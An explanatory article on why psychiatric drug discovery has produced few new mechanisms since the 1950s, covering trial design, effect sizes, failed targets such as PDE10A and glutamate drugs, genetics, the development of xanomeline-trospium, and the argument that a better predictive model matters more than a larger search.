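# Why psychiatric drug discovery stalled, and whether AI removes the bottlenecks

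## How psychiatric drugs are found and tested, and what has stalled

Psychiatric drugs are medicines for disorders of mood, thought and behaviour, chiefly depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, anxiety and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Innovation in Psychiatric Drug Development* (Havlik, Isaac and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one American adult in six has a prescription for at least one in a given year. Each drug acts on a target, a molecule in the body, usually a receptor or an enzyme. The drug's mechanism is what it does to that target. Most schizophrenia drugs, for example, work by blocking the dopamine D2 receptor.

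In the 1950s, doctors discovered by accident most of the mechanisms that psychiatric drugs use today. Deliberate research since then has made the drugs safer and easier to tolerate but has added few new mechanisms. That record makes psychiatry a hard test for the forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will compress many decades of medical progress into a few years. Whether AI can help depends on what has held the field back, and researchers disagree about that.

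### The accidental discoveries

Lithium came first, in 1949, when the Australian psychiatrist John Cade noticed that guinea pigs grew calm after he injected them with lithium salts, and then gave lithium to patients with mania. Chlorpromazine began as an aid to anaesthesia, and psychiatrists then saw that it eased mania and psychosis (hallucinations, delusions and disordered thought). Iproniazid was a tuberculosis drug that improved patients' mood. *What can triumphs and tribulations from Alzheimer's disease drug research tell us* (Becker, Seeman and colleagues, 2015) adds meprobamate, an early tranquilliser that started out as a preservative for penicillin. Imipramine, the other early antidepressant, was tried for schizophrenia, with disappointing results, before anyone tried it for depression.

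Pharmacologists later learned how these drugs worked. Chlorpromazine blocks dopamine receptors. Iproniazid disables an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine, three chemical messengers known together as the monoamines. Imipramine slows nerve cells' reabsorption of serotonin and noradrenaline. According to *Pathways to new drug discovery in neuropsychiatry* (Berk, 2012), researchers derived most of their beliefs about the neurobiology of these disorders, including the dopamine theory of schizophrenia, by working backwards from drugs that happened to work.

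Companies then used the first drugs as templates. Chemists kept the activity that seemed to produce the benefit and removed what caused the common side effects. Paul and Potter (2023), in *Finding new and better treatments for psychiatric disorders*, conclude that drugs have become safer and easier to tolerate since the 1960s but are arguably no more effective than the first ones. Paul was at Karuna Therapeutics, which was developing a drug with a new mechanism, so he had an interest in describing the old mechanisms as exhausted. But Becker and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

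Clozapine is the partial exception, and luck played an even larger part in its history. Chemists made it in 1959 as a variation on imipramine and expected an antidepressant. But it sedated animals, so researchers tested it against placebo in people with psychosis, and it worked. Psychiatrists thought it was weak because it did not cause the movement disorders that other antipsychotics caused. In a 1974 trial in Finland, 16 patients developed agranulocytosis, a collapse in the white blood cells that fight infection, and eight of them died. The manufacturer stopped its trials but kept supplying the drug to patients who were doing well on it. These patients did so well that American investigators demanded a new trial. The investigators made the test hard by enrolling only patients who had not responded to other antipsychotics, and clozapine succeeded.

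Nobody has yet explained why. Chemists modelled the later "atypical" antipsychotics on clozapine, but Becker and colleagues judge them no more effective than the first generation. They cite CATIE, a large comparison of newer and older antipsychotics in which the newer drugs showed no advantage in efficacy.

### From target to approval

In the modern process a company begins with a target. Its chemists screen large libraries of compounds for any that act on the target, then alter the most promising ones to make them more potent, safer and better able to reach the brain. Animal studies follow. Some of these check for toxicity and measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug, while others look for changes in behaviour that might predict an effect in patients. In the United States the company then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to begin human trials, which run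 in three phases:

- Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers.
- Phase 2 looks for the first evidence of benefit in patients.
- Phase 3 seeks to confirm that benefit in larger groups, and the company applies for approval on the strength of the results.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 14 years from first idea to launch for drugs of all kinds. Getting from the first human study to approval takes 8 to 10 of those years, which leaves roughly 4 to 6 for laboratory and animal work. IQVIA (2026), a company that collects data on drug development, reported that end-to-end timelines had lengthened again, matching their longest of the past decade.

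*Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs* (Ahn-Horst, Turner and Kesselheim, 2025) covers 16 novel drugs that the FDA approved between January 2013 and October 2024. For each drug, it gives the number of years between permission to start human trials and the application for approval. The median is 6.3 years. The shortest is 2.3 years, for dexmedetomidine, which was already in use as a hospital sedative. The longest is 17.7 years, for the antidepressant gepirone, which the FDA rejected three times. Because the list includes only approved drugs, it does not show how long companies spend on drugs that fail.

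The pivotal trials (those the FDA treated as essential to its decision) lasted a median of only six weeks, so treatment in them takes up a small part of the six years. Much of the rest goes to recruiting patients, running one trial after another and collecting longer-term safety data.

### How a trial measures improvement

Psychiatrists have no validated blood test or brain scan that shows whether depression or schizophrenia has improved. They use rating scales instead. A trained rater interviews the patient, scores a list of symptoms and adds up the scores, with higher totals meaning worse illness. Three scales dominate:

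| Scale | Disorder | Items | Range of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANSS (Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale) | Schizophrenia | 30 | 30 to 210 |
| HAMD (Hamilton Depression Scale), 17-item version | Depression | 17 | 0 to 52 |
| MADRS (Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale) | Depression | 10 | 0 to 60 |

The change in such a score is usually the endpoint, the outcome by which investigators judge a trial. Of the 46 pivotal trials that Ahn-Horst and colleagues examined, 45 used a clinical scale as the primary endpoint.

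A score can fall for many reasons besides the drug. People tend to enter trials when they feel at their worst and often get better with time. Attention from staff and the expectation of help may also lower their scores. Investigators therefore randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo, which looks the same but is inactive, and hide from patients and raters who is taking which. The placebo response is all the improvement in the placebo group, whatever its cause. The treatment effect is the difference in improvement between the drug and placebo groups.

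Suppose two groups of patients with depression start a trial with an average MADRS score of 32. After six weeks the drug group has fallen by 13 points, to 19, and the placebo group by 10 points, to 22. The placebo response is 10 points and the treatment effect is 3. To compare this with results on other scales, statisticians divide the treatment effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual patients' scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, then

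effect size = (13 − 10) / 10 = 0.3.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.3 means that the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of patients on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect. The two groups overlap heavily, and no one could tell from a single patient's recovery whether the drug caused it.

The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. The placebo response equals 77% of the improvement in the drug group, which is within the usual range of 60% to 80% that Paul and Potter give.

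### What "stalled" means in numbers

The number of new mechanisms psychiatry has gained depends on how they are counted. The table below covers drugs on the American market. It uses a strict rule, counting a mechanism as new only if its target lies outside the systems that the first generation of drugs for that disorder acted on.

| Period | Depression | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Blocking the breakdown of monoamines; blocking their reuptake | Blocking dopamine D2 receptors |
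| 1960s to 2000s | None | None |
| 2010s | Blocking NMDA receptors (2019); enhancing GABA-A receptors (2019, for postpartum depression) | None |
| 2020 to 2024 | None | Activating muscarinic receptors (2024) |

A looser rule would fill some of the gaps by counting the antidepressants of the 1980s that act selectively on serotonin, and the antipsychotics of the 2000s that partly activate the D2 receptor instead of simply blocking it. These refinements helped patients, mostly through milder side effects, but the field still worked on the same few targets for about sixty years.

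In a broader count, Havlik and colleagues identified 22 psychiatric approvals in the United States from 2012 to 2024: 21 new drugs and one new use for an existing drug. They classed 7 of the 22 (32%) as first-in-class, compared with 46% in dermatology over a similar period and 60% in oncology between 2006 and 2018. They also compared the 22 psychiatric approvals with 78 in dermatology, but this overstates dermatology's lead because 26 of its approvals were new uses for existing drugs. Counting only new drugs, dermatology had 52 approvals and psychiatry had 21.

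The first-in-class label is only a rough guide to novelty. Four of the seven drugs that carry it (flibanserin, pimavanserin, lumateperone and gepirone) act on serotonin or dopamine receptors, as older drugs do. But Havlik and colleagues don't give the label to suvorexant, a 2014 sleeping pill that was the first drug to block the receptors for orexin, a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness. Ahn-Horst and colleagues, who left out sleep disorders and sexual dysfunction, instead sorted their 16 drugs by mechanism and found that 11 worked through serotonin, noradrenaline or dopamine.

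Success rates in trials point to a smaller gap between psychiatry and the rest of medicine. The most detailed recent figures for all drugs cover 9,704 development programmes from 2011 to 2020, and Schuhmacher and colleagues report them by phase:

| Step | Share of programmes that succeeded, all drugs, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 to application | 57.8% |
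| Application to approval | 90.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% |

More drugs fail in Phase 2, where they first have to show benefit in patients, than in any other phase. Estimates of the overall success rate vary with the method. Schuhmacher and colleagues found a rate of 14.3% at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, partly because they counted each active ingredient once and ignored later attempts to extend it to other diseases.

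Havlik and colleagues cite a failure rate of over 93% for psychiatric drugs from phase 1 onwards, so fewer than 7 in 100 reach approval. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates with digital measures and biomarkers* ranks psychiatry last among 21 therapeutic areas in both phase 1 and phase 2, and third from last in phase 3. Still, an approval rate just under 7% is close to the 7.9% for all drugs, and the two figures may come from different years or methods, so the difference between them is not reliable evidence of a stall.

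Success rates also don't measure novelty. Another D2 blocker counts as a success even though it adds no new mechanism, and companies have succeeded far more often with familiar mechanisms than with new ones. Scores of new targets looked promising in behavioural and genetic studies and led to compounds in human trials, but Paul and Potter could name few, if any, successes among them.

### The company withdrawals

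Several large drug companies cut back psychiatric research around 2010. BioCentury's *A mind for precompetitive collaboration* reports that in February 2010 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) announced plans to end its discovery research in depression and pain, and that in March AstraZeneca stopped research in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. Novartis later closed its neuroscience site in Basel. BioSpace's *Novartis AG to Shut Down Brain Research Facility*, which reproduces a report from the journal *Nature*, adds that Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi had also pulled back. Novartis still planned new programmes on the genetics of psychiatric disorders, and AstraZeneca kept developing an antidepressant candidate already in trials.

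GSK's head of research, Moncef Slaoui, explained the decision to Reuters in an article that Arab News carried. He said that 50% of patients in a depression trial might respond to placebo and 55% to the drug. At those rates, a doctor would have to treat 20 patients to get one more response than placebo would produce. He added that even approved drugs sometimes miss their endpoint. GSK saw no reason to continue without compelling new science.

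Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), gave the best-known explanation in 2012. In a passage that Berk quotes, he wrote that drug discovery for psychiatric disorders was "at a near standstill" and that the companies' departure was removing much of the capacity to restart it. He attributed the problem mainly to the science, because researchers did not know the molecular basis of the disorders, had lost confidence in their animal models, and had no biomarkers (measurable biological signs of an illness) for judging a trial. In WBUR's *Why Has Psychiatric Drug Development Stalled Lately?* (2013), he described psychiatric drugs as highly profitable, so lack of demand was not the cause.

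### New mechanisms since 2019

Hyman's standstill did not last. Three mechanisms new to the treatment of depression or schizophrenia have reached American patients since he wrote, all of them from 2019 onwards:

- March 2019: esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has resisted other treatment. It blocks the NMDA receptor, which responds to the messenger glutamate. A tablet that combines dextromethorphan, another NMDA blocker, with the older antidepressant bupropion followed in August 2022.
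- March 2019: brexanolone, a 60-hour infusion for postpartum depression. It strengthens the response of the GABA-A receptor to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Zuranolone, a drug with the same mechanism that patients take by mouth, followed in August 2023.
- September 2024: xanomeline-trospium, for schizophrenia. It activates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the messenger acetylcholine, and does not block dopamine receptors.

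Three in six years is a fast rate for a field that had gone decades without one, but two of the three, esketamine and brexanolone, were approved for particular groups of patients and not for depression in general. Independent assessors have also rarely given high ratings to the wider group of newly approved drugs. Havlik and colleagues checked the ratings that French, German and Canadian bodies had given to the 19 drugs approved before 2023. They found two "high" ratings for added benefit, both from the French national authority and both for new uses of older antipsychotics. Many of the drugs had no rating at all, and xanomeline-trospium was approved too late to be included.

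More candidates are in development. *The Psychiatric Pipeline in Review* (Kuntz, 2026), a round-up, links to positive early results for a drug that activates the orexin-2 receptor in adults with ADHD, and to a phase 3 programme in depression for a modified form of psilocin, the active product of psilocybin mushrooms. Early positive results in this field have often not held up. BioSpace's *5 Depression Trials That Failed in 2025* reports that Johnson & Johnson dropped its candidate for major depression, while the smaller company Neumora continued after a failure and changed how it ran its remaining trials.

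### Are the existing drugs weak?

One reason for alarm is that existing psychiatric drugs do too little. Paul and Potter describe the effect sizes of many, if not most, of them as limited. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates* reports an estimate that about 70% of people with major depression do not reach remission on their first antidepressant.

Defenders of the drugs reply that many widely accepted treatments for bodily illness also have modest effect sizes. The comparison is a fair check on pessimism about psychiatry in particular, but it has limits. Effect sizes put a fall in a depression score and a fall in blood pressure on the same scale without showing that the two matter equally to a patient. Doctors also value blood pressure drugs mainly because they prevent strokes and heart attacks years later, and six-week psychiatric trials don't measure any comparable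 benefit.

*How pharmacology can aid in the diagnosis of mental disorders* offers a different defence, suggesting that trials may have enrolled the wrong patients. Trials tend to leave out people with the most severe illness because they often cannot give informed consent, yet antidepressants appear to work better in severe depression than in mild. If so, the published averages understate how much the drugs help those who need them most. This remains a conjecture until someone runs trials in such patients. Even if it is right, it would mean that the old mechanisms are more useful than they appear, but it would not explain why so few new ones have followed.

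There are three main explanations for that shortage. Paul and Potter, like Hyman, argue that scientists know too little about the biology of mental illness to choose good new targets. Others argue that some abandoned drugs worked, but that trials failed to detect the benefit as placebo responses rose. Still others say that regulators' demands and competition from cheap older drugs can make a new psychiatric drug a poor investment even when the science is sound.

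## The case that too little is known about the biology

Companies choose a target because they believe changing it will change the illness. They had good grounds for that belief in Parkinson's disease. Postmortem studies had shown that patients lose the brain cells that make dopamine, and L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, relieved their movement problems. Paul and Potter contrast this with psychiatry, where researchers spent almost two decades from the early 1970s looking for similar chemical differences in patients' brains, spinal fluid, blood and urine. Many small studies reported such differences, but none held up well enough to guide a treatment.

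Psychiatrists still diagnose illnesses by their symptoms and course. In a 2023 interview (Ulrich's *Q&A*), Steven Hyman said that many different processes appear to lead to depression, and that nobody can yet group patients by the process that made them ill. According to *Psychotropic Taxonomies*, choosing a drug target rationally requires a deep understanding of a disease's molecular mechanisms, which researchers don't have for any common psychiatric disorder. A drug can therefore act on its target as intended and still not help the patient.

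This explanation accounts for why psychiatry fell behind fields that had the same tools. Cancer researchers also got gene sequencing, huge compound libraries and automated screening, but they could use them on known disease processes. If the explanation is right, psychiatric drugs aimed at targets that researchers chose by reasoning should mostly fail, even in trials good enough to detect a drug that works. Successes should come mainly from old mechanisms or luck.

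### Animal tests built around old drugs

The best-known animal test for antidepressants is the forced swim test. A researcher puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water it can't escape from. The animal struggles for a while and then floats. In the late 1970s pharmacologists found that antidepressants such as imipramine made rodents struggle longer, and companies began using the test to look for new drugs.

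Researchers disagree about what it means when a rodent stops swimming and floats. The animal may be in something like despair, or it may have learned that struggling is useless and be saving its energy. The timing also doesn't match that in patients, who usually wait weeks to feel better, while the drugs change how a rodent swims within about a day. *Encore*, a review of animal models of depression, warns that nobody can be certain that an animal has emotional symptoms.

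Tests for schizophrenia drugs have a similar weakness. In one common version, researchers give a rodent amphetamine, which releases dopamine and makes the animal run about, and then check whether a candidate drug calms it. A dopamine blocker will almost always pass. Paul and Potter point out that researchers validated most of these tests with drugs that share a mechanism, so the tests are best suited to finding "me too" versions of the same drugs. A compound that would help patients through another mechanism may fail the test and never reach them, and nobody knows how many such compounds companies have discarded.

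Drugs with familiar mechanisms still succeed. *February 2026 in Review* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the FDA approved milsaperidone, another atypical antipsychotic, for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. In a phase 2 schizophrenia trial, all three doses of LB-102, a modified version of the older dopamine blocker amisulpride, beat placebo by 4.7 to 6.8 points on the PANSS (*LB Pharma's twist on old Sanofi drug passes schizophrenia test*, Fierce Biotech).

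Some researchers think animal models are blamed too much. *Using animal models for the studies of schizophrenia and depression* describes how, in animals, the loss of certain inhibitory cells makes the hippocampus overactive, which raises dopamine. Studies of patients have found the same cell loss, overactivity and excess dopamine. But drugs aimed at this circuit failed in patients, so a model can be right about a piece of biology and still be poor at predicting which drugs will work. Hyman thinks companies are right to distrust animal models, but that researchers need living brains to study how a disease works, because clusters of human brain cells grown in a dish "are not brains".

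### Why a slightly better model beats a much bigger search

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) defines a model's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on a later, more definitive measure, such as results in patients. It is expressed as a correlation, r, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the model is no guide at all.

Drug research became less productive per dollar well beyond psychiatry, even as its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and gene sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years.

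A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose that every candidate has a score in the animal model and a true quality in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and both are in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. The company tests N candidates in the model and picks the one with the highest score. A candidate that scores y in the model has an expected quality of r × y in patients, so for the winner

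expected quality in patients = r × (expected highest of N draws from a standard bell curve).

The second term grows very slowly. It is about 2.51 for a hundred candidates, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.86 for a million.

| Candidates tested | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 2.43 |

A company that tests a million candidates in a model with r = 0.1 can expect a drug 0.49 standard deviations better than average, while one that tests a hundred in a model with r = 0.3 can expect 0.75. The first company would have to test roughly 20 trillion candidates to match that.

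Scannell and Bosley reach the same conclusion with a fuller model, in which candidates must pass a threshold at each stage. Across much of the range they examined, raising r by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates. Adding more weak tests doesn't make up for a low r. In one example, where a tenth of all candidates would succeed in patients, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds using a single test at r = 0.9, but 70 using three tests in a row at r = 0.6.

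They also suggest why research grew less efficient as the tools improved. When a disease's models predict well, researchers soon find good treatments and move on to diseases whose models predict badly. This is a hypothesis, but it describes psychiatry's position well.

Nobody has measured r for the forced swim test or similar tests. Measuring it would mean giving patients a large number of compounds, including many that had failed in animals. Scannell and Bosley say that any estimate will be an educated guess at best. The calculation therefore shows how much harm a poor model would do, but not whether psychiatry's models are that poor. It also suggests that AI would help more by predicting more accurately what will happen in patients, which moves a company along a row of the table, than by designing more molecules, which moves it down a column, where the gains are small.

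### Reasoned targets that failed

The best evidence that the models predict badly comes from drugs that had a good scientific rationale. Substance P, a messenger involved in pain and stress, acts on the NK1 receptor. In 1998 Merck reported that an NK1 blocker, aprepitant, had beaten placebo and matched the antidepressant paroxetine in 213 patients with depression. Aprepitant then failed in five phase 3 trials. Brain scans had shown that the drug occupied nearly all the NK1 receptors, so a low dose probably doesn't explain the failures.

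The CRF1 receptor looked just as promising. It responds to the hormone that sets off the body's stress response, which is overactive in many people with severe depression. A CRF1 blocker seemed to help in a study of about 20 patients, but the study had no placebo group. Pfizer later tested a different blocker, CP-316,311, against placebo and stopped the trial early because the drug did no better. Sertraline, an ordinary antidepressant, beat placebo in the same trial.

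Glutamate was the leading alternative to dopamine in schizophrenia research. The drugs PCP and ketamine block the NMDA receptor, one of glutamate's main receptors, and can cause symptoms like those of schizophrenia in healthy people. Researchers inferred that NMDA receptors might be underactive in the illness, and companies tried several ways to compensate.

Eli Lilly's pomaglumetad acts on two other glutamate receptors, which reduce glutamate release. According to Science News' *No New Meds*, a similar molecule blocked the effects of PCP in mice, and pomaglumetad appeared to reduce psychosis in small pilot studies. In March 2011, Lilly began enrolling 1,100 people in a phase 3 trial. The drug failed, and Lilly stopped developing it in 2012. Denovo Biopharma, which now owns the drug, plans a new phase 2 trial in people in their first episode of psychosis or at high risk of one.

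Other companies tried to raise the level of glycine, which the NMDA receptor needs alongside glutamate. Roche's bitopertin seemed to improve negative symptoms, such as lack of motivation and social withdrawal, in a phase 2 trial of 323 patients, but later trials did not confirm the benefit. Boehringer Ingelheim developed iclepertin to treat problems with memory and attention. *Emerging non-D2 receptor-based therapies for schizophrenia* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phase 2 trial of 509 patients in which the drug improved scores on a set of cognitive tests. In three later phase 3 trials, 1,835 patients took iclepertin or placebo for up to 26 weeks. The difference between the groups was 0.127 points on a scale whose standard deviation in the general population is 10.

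Luvadaxistat, which also acts on the NMDA system, had a similar outcome. It improved cognition in one phase 2 trial but not in the next, reported in *A phase 2 randomized controlled trial of luvadaxistat* (Khin, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

Part of this pattern is statistical, because companies take forward the drugs with the best early results, and some of those results are good by chance. The failures are also hard to interpret. Paul and Potter note that for most such drugs there is little evidence that the dose had the intended effect in the brain, so a negative trial may provide no evidence about the target.

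One proposed remedy is to show that a drug changes a relevant brain process before starting a large trial. Its proponents' leading example in 2023 was aticaprant, which blocks the kappa opioid receptor. An NIMH-funded study had shown that it altered brain activity during a reward task, and a phase 2 trial in depression was positive. Johnson & Johnson nevertheless dropped it for depression in 2025 because it did not work well enough. Evidence that a drug changes a brain process rules out the possibility that it failed for lack of an effect there, but it can't show that the effect matters to the illness.

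### PDE10A: the same target, different results

The long record of one drug target, the enzyme PDE10A, shows how difficult it is to give up on an idea at the right time. Geneticists identified PDE10A in 1999. It breaks down two molecules that carry signals inside cells. In the brain it occurs almost entirely in one type of cell in the striatum, a region that helps select actions and receives a dense supply of dopamine.

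These cells form two pathways. Cells in the direct pathway carry dopamine D1 receptors and promote an action, while those in the indirect pathway carry D2 receptors and suppress competing actions. Existing antipsychotics probably work at least partly by stopping dopamine from inhibiting the indirect pathway. PDE10A is present in both pathways, but rodents given PDE10A inhibitors behaved much like rodents given D2 blockers, so researchers concluded that the inhibitors, too, acted mainly on the indirect pathway.

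In *PDE10A Inhibitors* (2021), Menniti, Chappie and Schmidt count more than 15 companies that filed patents on these drugs and 12 compounds that reached the clinic. Two of the three were scientists at Pfizer, which had run the first large trial. In that trial, 148 patients took one of two doses of a PDE10A inhibitor for four weeks, 74 took placebo and 37 took risperidone, a standard D2 blocker. Neither dose beat placebo. Risperidone did, even though its group was half the size of each dose group, so the trial could detect a drug that worked.

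Pfizer then tested its drug as an addition to existing treatment in patients who still had symptoms, but stopped the trial early when an interim analysis showed little chance of success. Takeda's drug missed its PANSS endpoint in 164 patients, although doctors' overall ratings improved. Lundbeck also halted a trial of a third drug, aimed at negative symptoms, after an interim analysis. *Effects of PDE10A inhibitor MK-8189 in people with an acute episode* (2024) reported only a trend towards benefit for a fourth drug, Merck's MK-8189, in a trial with 90 patients on the drug and 89 on placebo.

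A small Polish company, Celon Pharma, then got a positive result with a PDE10A inhibitor. Before that, PDE10A had looked like a perfect example of how rodent tests pick out compounds that imitate old drugs but don't help people. *"Improved" PDE10A Inhibitor Exhibits Antipsychotic Effect* (Bender, 2026) describes a phase 2 trial that randomly assigned 189 patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia to alofropodect at 20 mg or 40 mg, or to placebo, for four weeks. The endpoint was the score on the part of the PANSS that covers hallucinations, delusions and similar symptoms. It fell by 3.70 points more than on placebo at the lower dose and 6.35 points more at the higher dose. Total PANSS scores fell by at least 30% in 42.3% of patients on the higher dose, 15.4% on the lower dose and 3.8% on placebo.

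Celon's researchers attribute this to how quickly the drug detaches from the enzyme. Menniti and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that inhibitors of this kind act more strongly on the indirect pathway. In preclinical tests, alofropodect also causes catalepsy, a rigid stillness, as D2 blockers do. The researchers say other PDE10A inhibitors don't cause it. The drug may therefore work better because its effects are closer to those of D2 blockers. Some patients developed movement problems, a familiar side effect of D2 blockers.

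If a larger trial confirms the result, the earlier drugs failed because they inhibited PDE10A in the wrong way, and those failures nearly led companies to abandon a good target. There are reasons to wait for that trial. Each group had only about 63 patients, and 32 of the 189 did not finish. The response rate on placebo was unusually low, which makes it easier for a drug to look effective. Patients and raters could also have guessed who was on the drug from sleepiness and movement problems.

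### What genetics offers

Genetic studies could free drug discovery from its dependence on existing drugs, because they start from patients. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder run strongly in families, and Paul and Potter recall that many researchers expected to find the responsible genes quickly.

The largest studies compare common genetic variants in people with and without a disorder. In 2022 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international research group, compared about 77,000 people with schizophrenia and 244,000 without it, and found 287 regions of the genome linked to the illness. A depression study in 2025, with nearly 690,000 patients, found about 700 linked variants. Almost all of these variants have tiny effects. About 1% of people develop schizophrenia in their lifetime, and a variant that raises the odds by 5% would bring a person's risk to about 1.05%.

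Rare mutations can have much larger effects. In another 2022 study, researchers sequenced the genes of about 24,000 people with schizophrenia and found ten genes in which damaging mutations raise the odds of the disorder at least threefold. Some of these genes encode parts of glutamate receptors, including the NMDA receptor, and chemists know how to make drugs that act on these receptors.

Across medicine, genetic evidence is a good guide to drug targets. Minikel and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2024 that a drug mechanism with genetic support is 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as one without. The advantage was larger when there was more confidence about which gene was responsible, but the size of the genetic effect made little difference.

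A genetic variant's tiny effect on risk is no reason to dismiss a drug target, because a drug can change a protein's activity far more than a common variant does. For example, one of the common variants linked to schizophrenia lies near the gene for the D2 receptor and barely changes anyone's risk, yet drugs that block the receptor work.

Working out what the variant does is harder. Most common variants lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and a linked region may contain several genes. A chemist has to know which gene matters, whether to increase or reduce its activity, in which cells, and at what age. Some of these questions remain open even for the rare mutations. These mutations weaken NMDA receptors, which suggests that strengthening the receptors should help, but bitopertin and iclepertin were meant to do that. Paul and Potter ask whether such drugs come too late because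 the damage happens while the brain is developing.

The field has still made progress. *Innovative solutions to novel drug development in mental health* reported in 2013 that genetics had found no targets suitable for drugs. Ten years later, Hyman told Ulrich that genetics had given psychiatry its "first durable insights into disease mechanisms". But no approved psychiatric drug has yet come from genetic research.

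### Xanomeline's second career

Xanomeline, the first schizophrenia drug in decades with a new mechanism, began as a failed Alzheimer's treatment. Eli Lilly developed it in the early 1990s to improve memory by activating muscarinic receptors. In a large phase 2 trial it improved cognition only modestly. But about 30% of the patients also had psychotic symptoms or disruptive behaviour, and these eased strikingly on the drug.

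In a trial for Alzheimer's disease, Lilly's drug xanomeline reduced psychotic symptoms. The finding was statistically weak because nobody had planned to test for it, but it justified a small placebo-controlled trial in schizophrenia, which was positive. Lilly went no further because xanomeline also activated muscarinic receptors in the gut, causing nausea and vomiting. Karuna Therapeutics later solved this by adding trospium, an existing drug that blocks muscarinic receptors but does not enter the brain.

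Two phase 3 trials tested the combination against placebo in patients with acute psychosis. After five weeks, PANSS scores had fallen 9.6 points more on the drug than on placebo in one trial and 8.4 points more in the other. The effect sizes were 0.61 and 0.60, about twice that in the earlier worked example on depression. Wang and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of three trials, with 674 patients, in which the difference was 9.7 points. Patients on the drug gained no more weight and had no more movement problems than patients on placebo, although about a fifth had nausea. The FDA based its 2024 approval on these trials.

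Researchers think that activating one of these receptors, M4, reduces dopamine release. The drug may therefore treat psychosis by dampening dopamine signaling, as older antipsychotics do, but through a different receptor. If so, its effect supports the old dopamine theory of psychosis.

Later results are mixed. A trial that added xanomeline-trospium to patients' existing antipsychotic missed its endpoint. The existing drug may have left little room for improvement, or the two mechanisms may overlap. Bristol Myers Squibb, which now owns the drug, is also testing it in people with Alzheimer's, the group in which Lilly first saw the effect. *Clinical Data From Phase 3 ADEPT Studies Evaluating KarXT* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that scores for hallucinations and delusions fell from 14.4 to about 2.4 over 12 weeks. None of these patients took placebo, so the drug's share of the improvement is unknown.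 The placebo-controlled parts of the trials are still running.

Once a mechanism has worked in patients, rivals no longer have to guess at the target. They have still struggled to match the original:

- MapLight's ML-007C-MA activates M1 and M4 receptors, as xanomeline does. Kuntz (2026), in *Phase 2 Topline Results From ZEPHYR Trial*, gives a difference from placebo of 4.5 PANSS points for the twice-daily dose, an effect size of 0.37. The once-daily dose missed the endpoint. MapLight lost about two-thirds of its market value within days because, as Bell (2026), in *MapLight CEO on what investors missed in the biotech's schizophrenia data*, explains, investors thought the drug looked weaker than Bristol Myers Squibb's.
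- Neurocrine's drug worked at the lowest of four doses, and the three higher doses failed, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neurocrine's KarXT rival hits in phase 2 schizophrenia trial*. Normally a higher dose should work at least as well until side effects get in the way, so the one success may owe something to chance.
- AbbVie's emraclidine, which acts on M4 alone, failed in phase 2.
- Neurosterix's NTX-253, which strengthens the M4 receptor's response to acetylcholine, has finished phase 1. The company plans a phase 2 trial, as Kuntz (2026), in *Phase 1 Clinical Studies Completed*, reports.

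Menniti and colleagues listed 14 mechanisms that companies tried for schizophrenia after chlorpromazine. Only xanomeline came close to the D2 blockers in efficacy, and its effect on psychosis was discovered by accident.

### Drugs that came before theories

That history is also the best reply to Hyman. If nobody needed to understand schizophrenia to discover chlorpromazine or xanomeline, ignorance of the biology cannot be the whole reason for the stall. The use of ketamine for depression also began with a chance observation. Researchers noticed that the drug, an anaesthetic, lifted the mood of some patients with schizophrenia, which led to its use in depression and eventually to esketamine. Interest in psychedelics as antidepressants also goes back to chance observations, in people dying of cancer.

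Scannell and Bosley's argument explains why this approach worked so well. Doctors in the 1950s tried few compounds and often tested them badly by modern standards, but they tested them in people with the illness. Few things predict a drug's effect in patients better than its effect in other patients. In the table's terms, N was tiny and r was very high.

Paul and Potter want the field to do more of this deliberately, with small studies in patients, even without a placebo group. Such studies often make a useless drug look good, because patients tend to improve anyway. But Paul and Potter think these studies are less likely to make a good drug look useless, so a company could use them to drop failures cheaply.

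Their example is brexanolone, the infusion for postpartum depression, which helped in a small study of this kind before it succeeded against placebo. But brexanolone is also the best case for understanding the biology first. It is a form of allopregnanolone, a hormone product whose levels rise during pregnancy and fall sharply after birth. Mice lacking one part of the GABA-A receptor, which the drug targets, neglected or killed their pups, and drugs like allopregnanolone corrected the behaviour. Paul has a stake in this story, as one of the researchers who showed in 1986 how such hormone products act on the receptor, but the biological research did come before the drug.

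Postpartum depression may be unusually easy to approach in this way, because it follows a known event and a measurable change in hormones. Most depression has no such starting point. Discovery by chance is also limited, because doctors can only notice unexpected benefits in drugs that people already take, and Scannell and Bosley put the number of approved drug molecules at only about 1,000.

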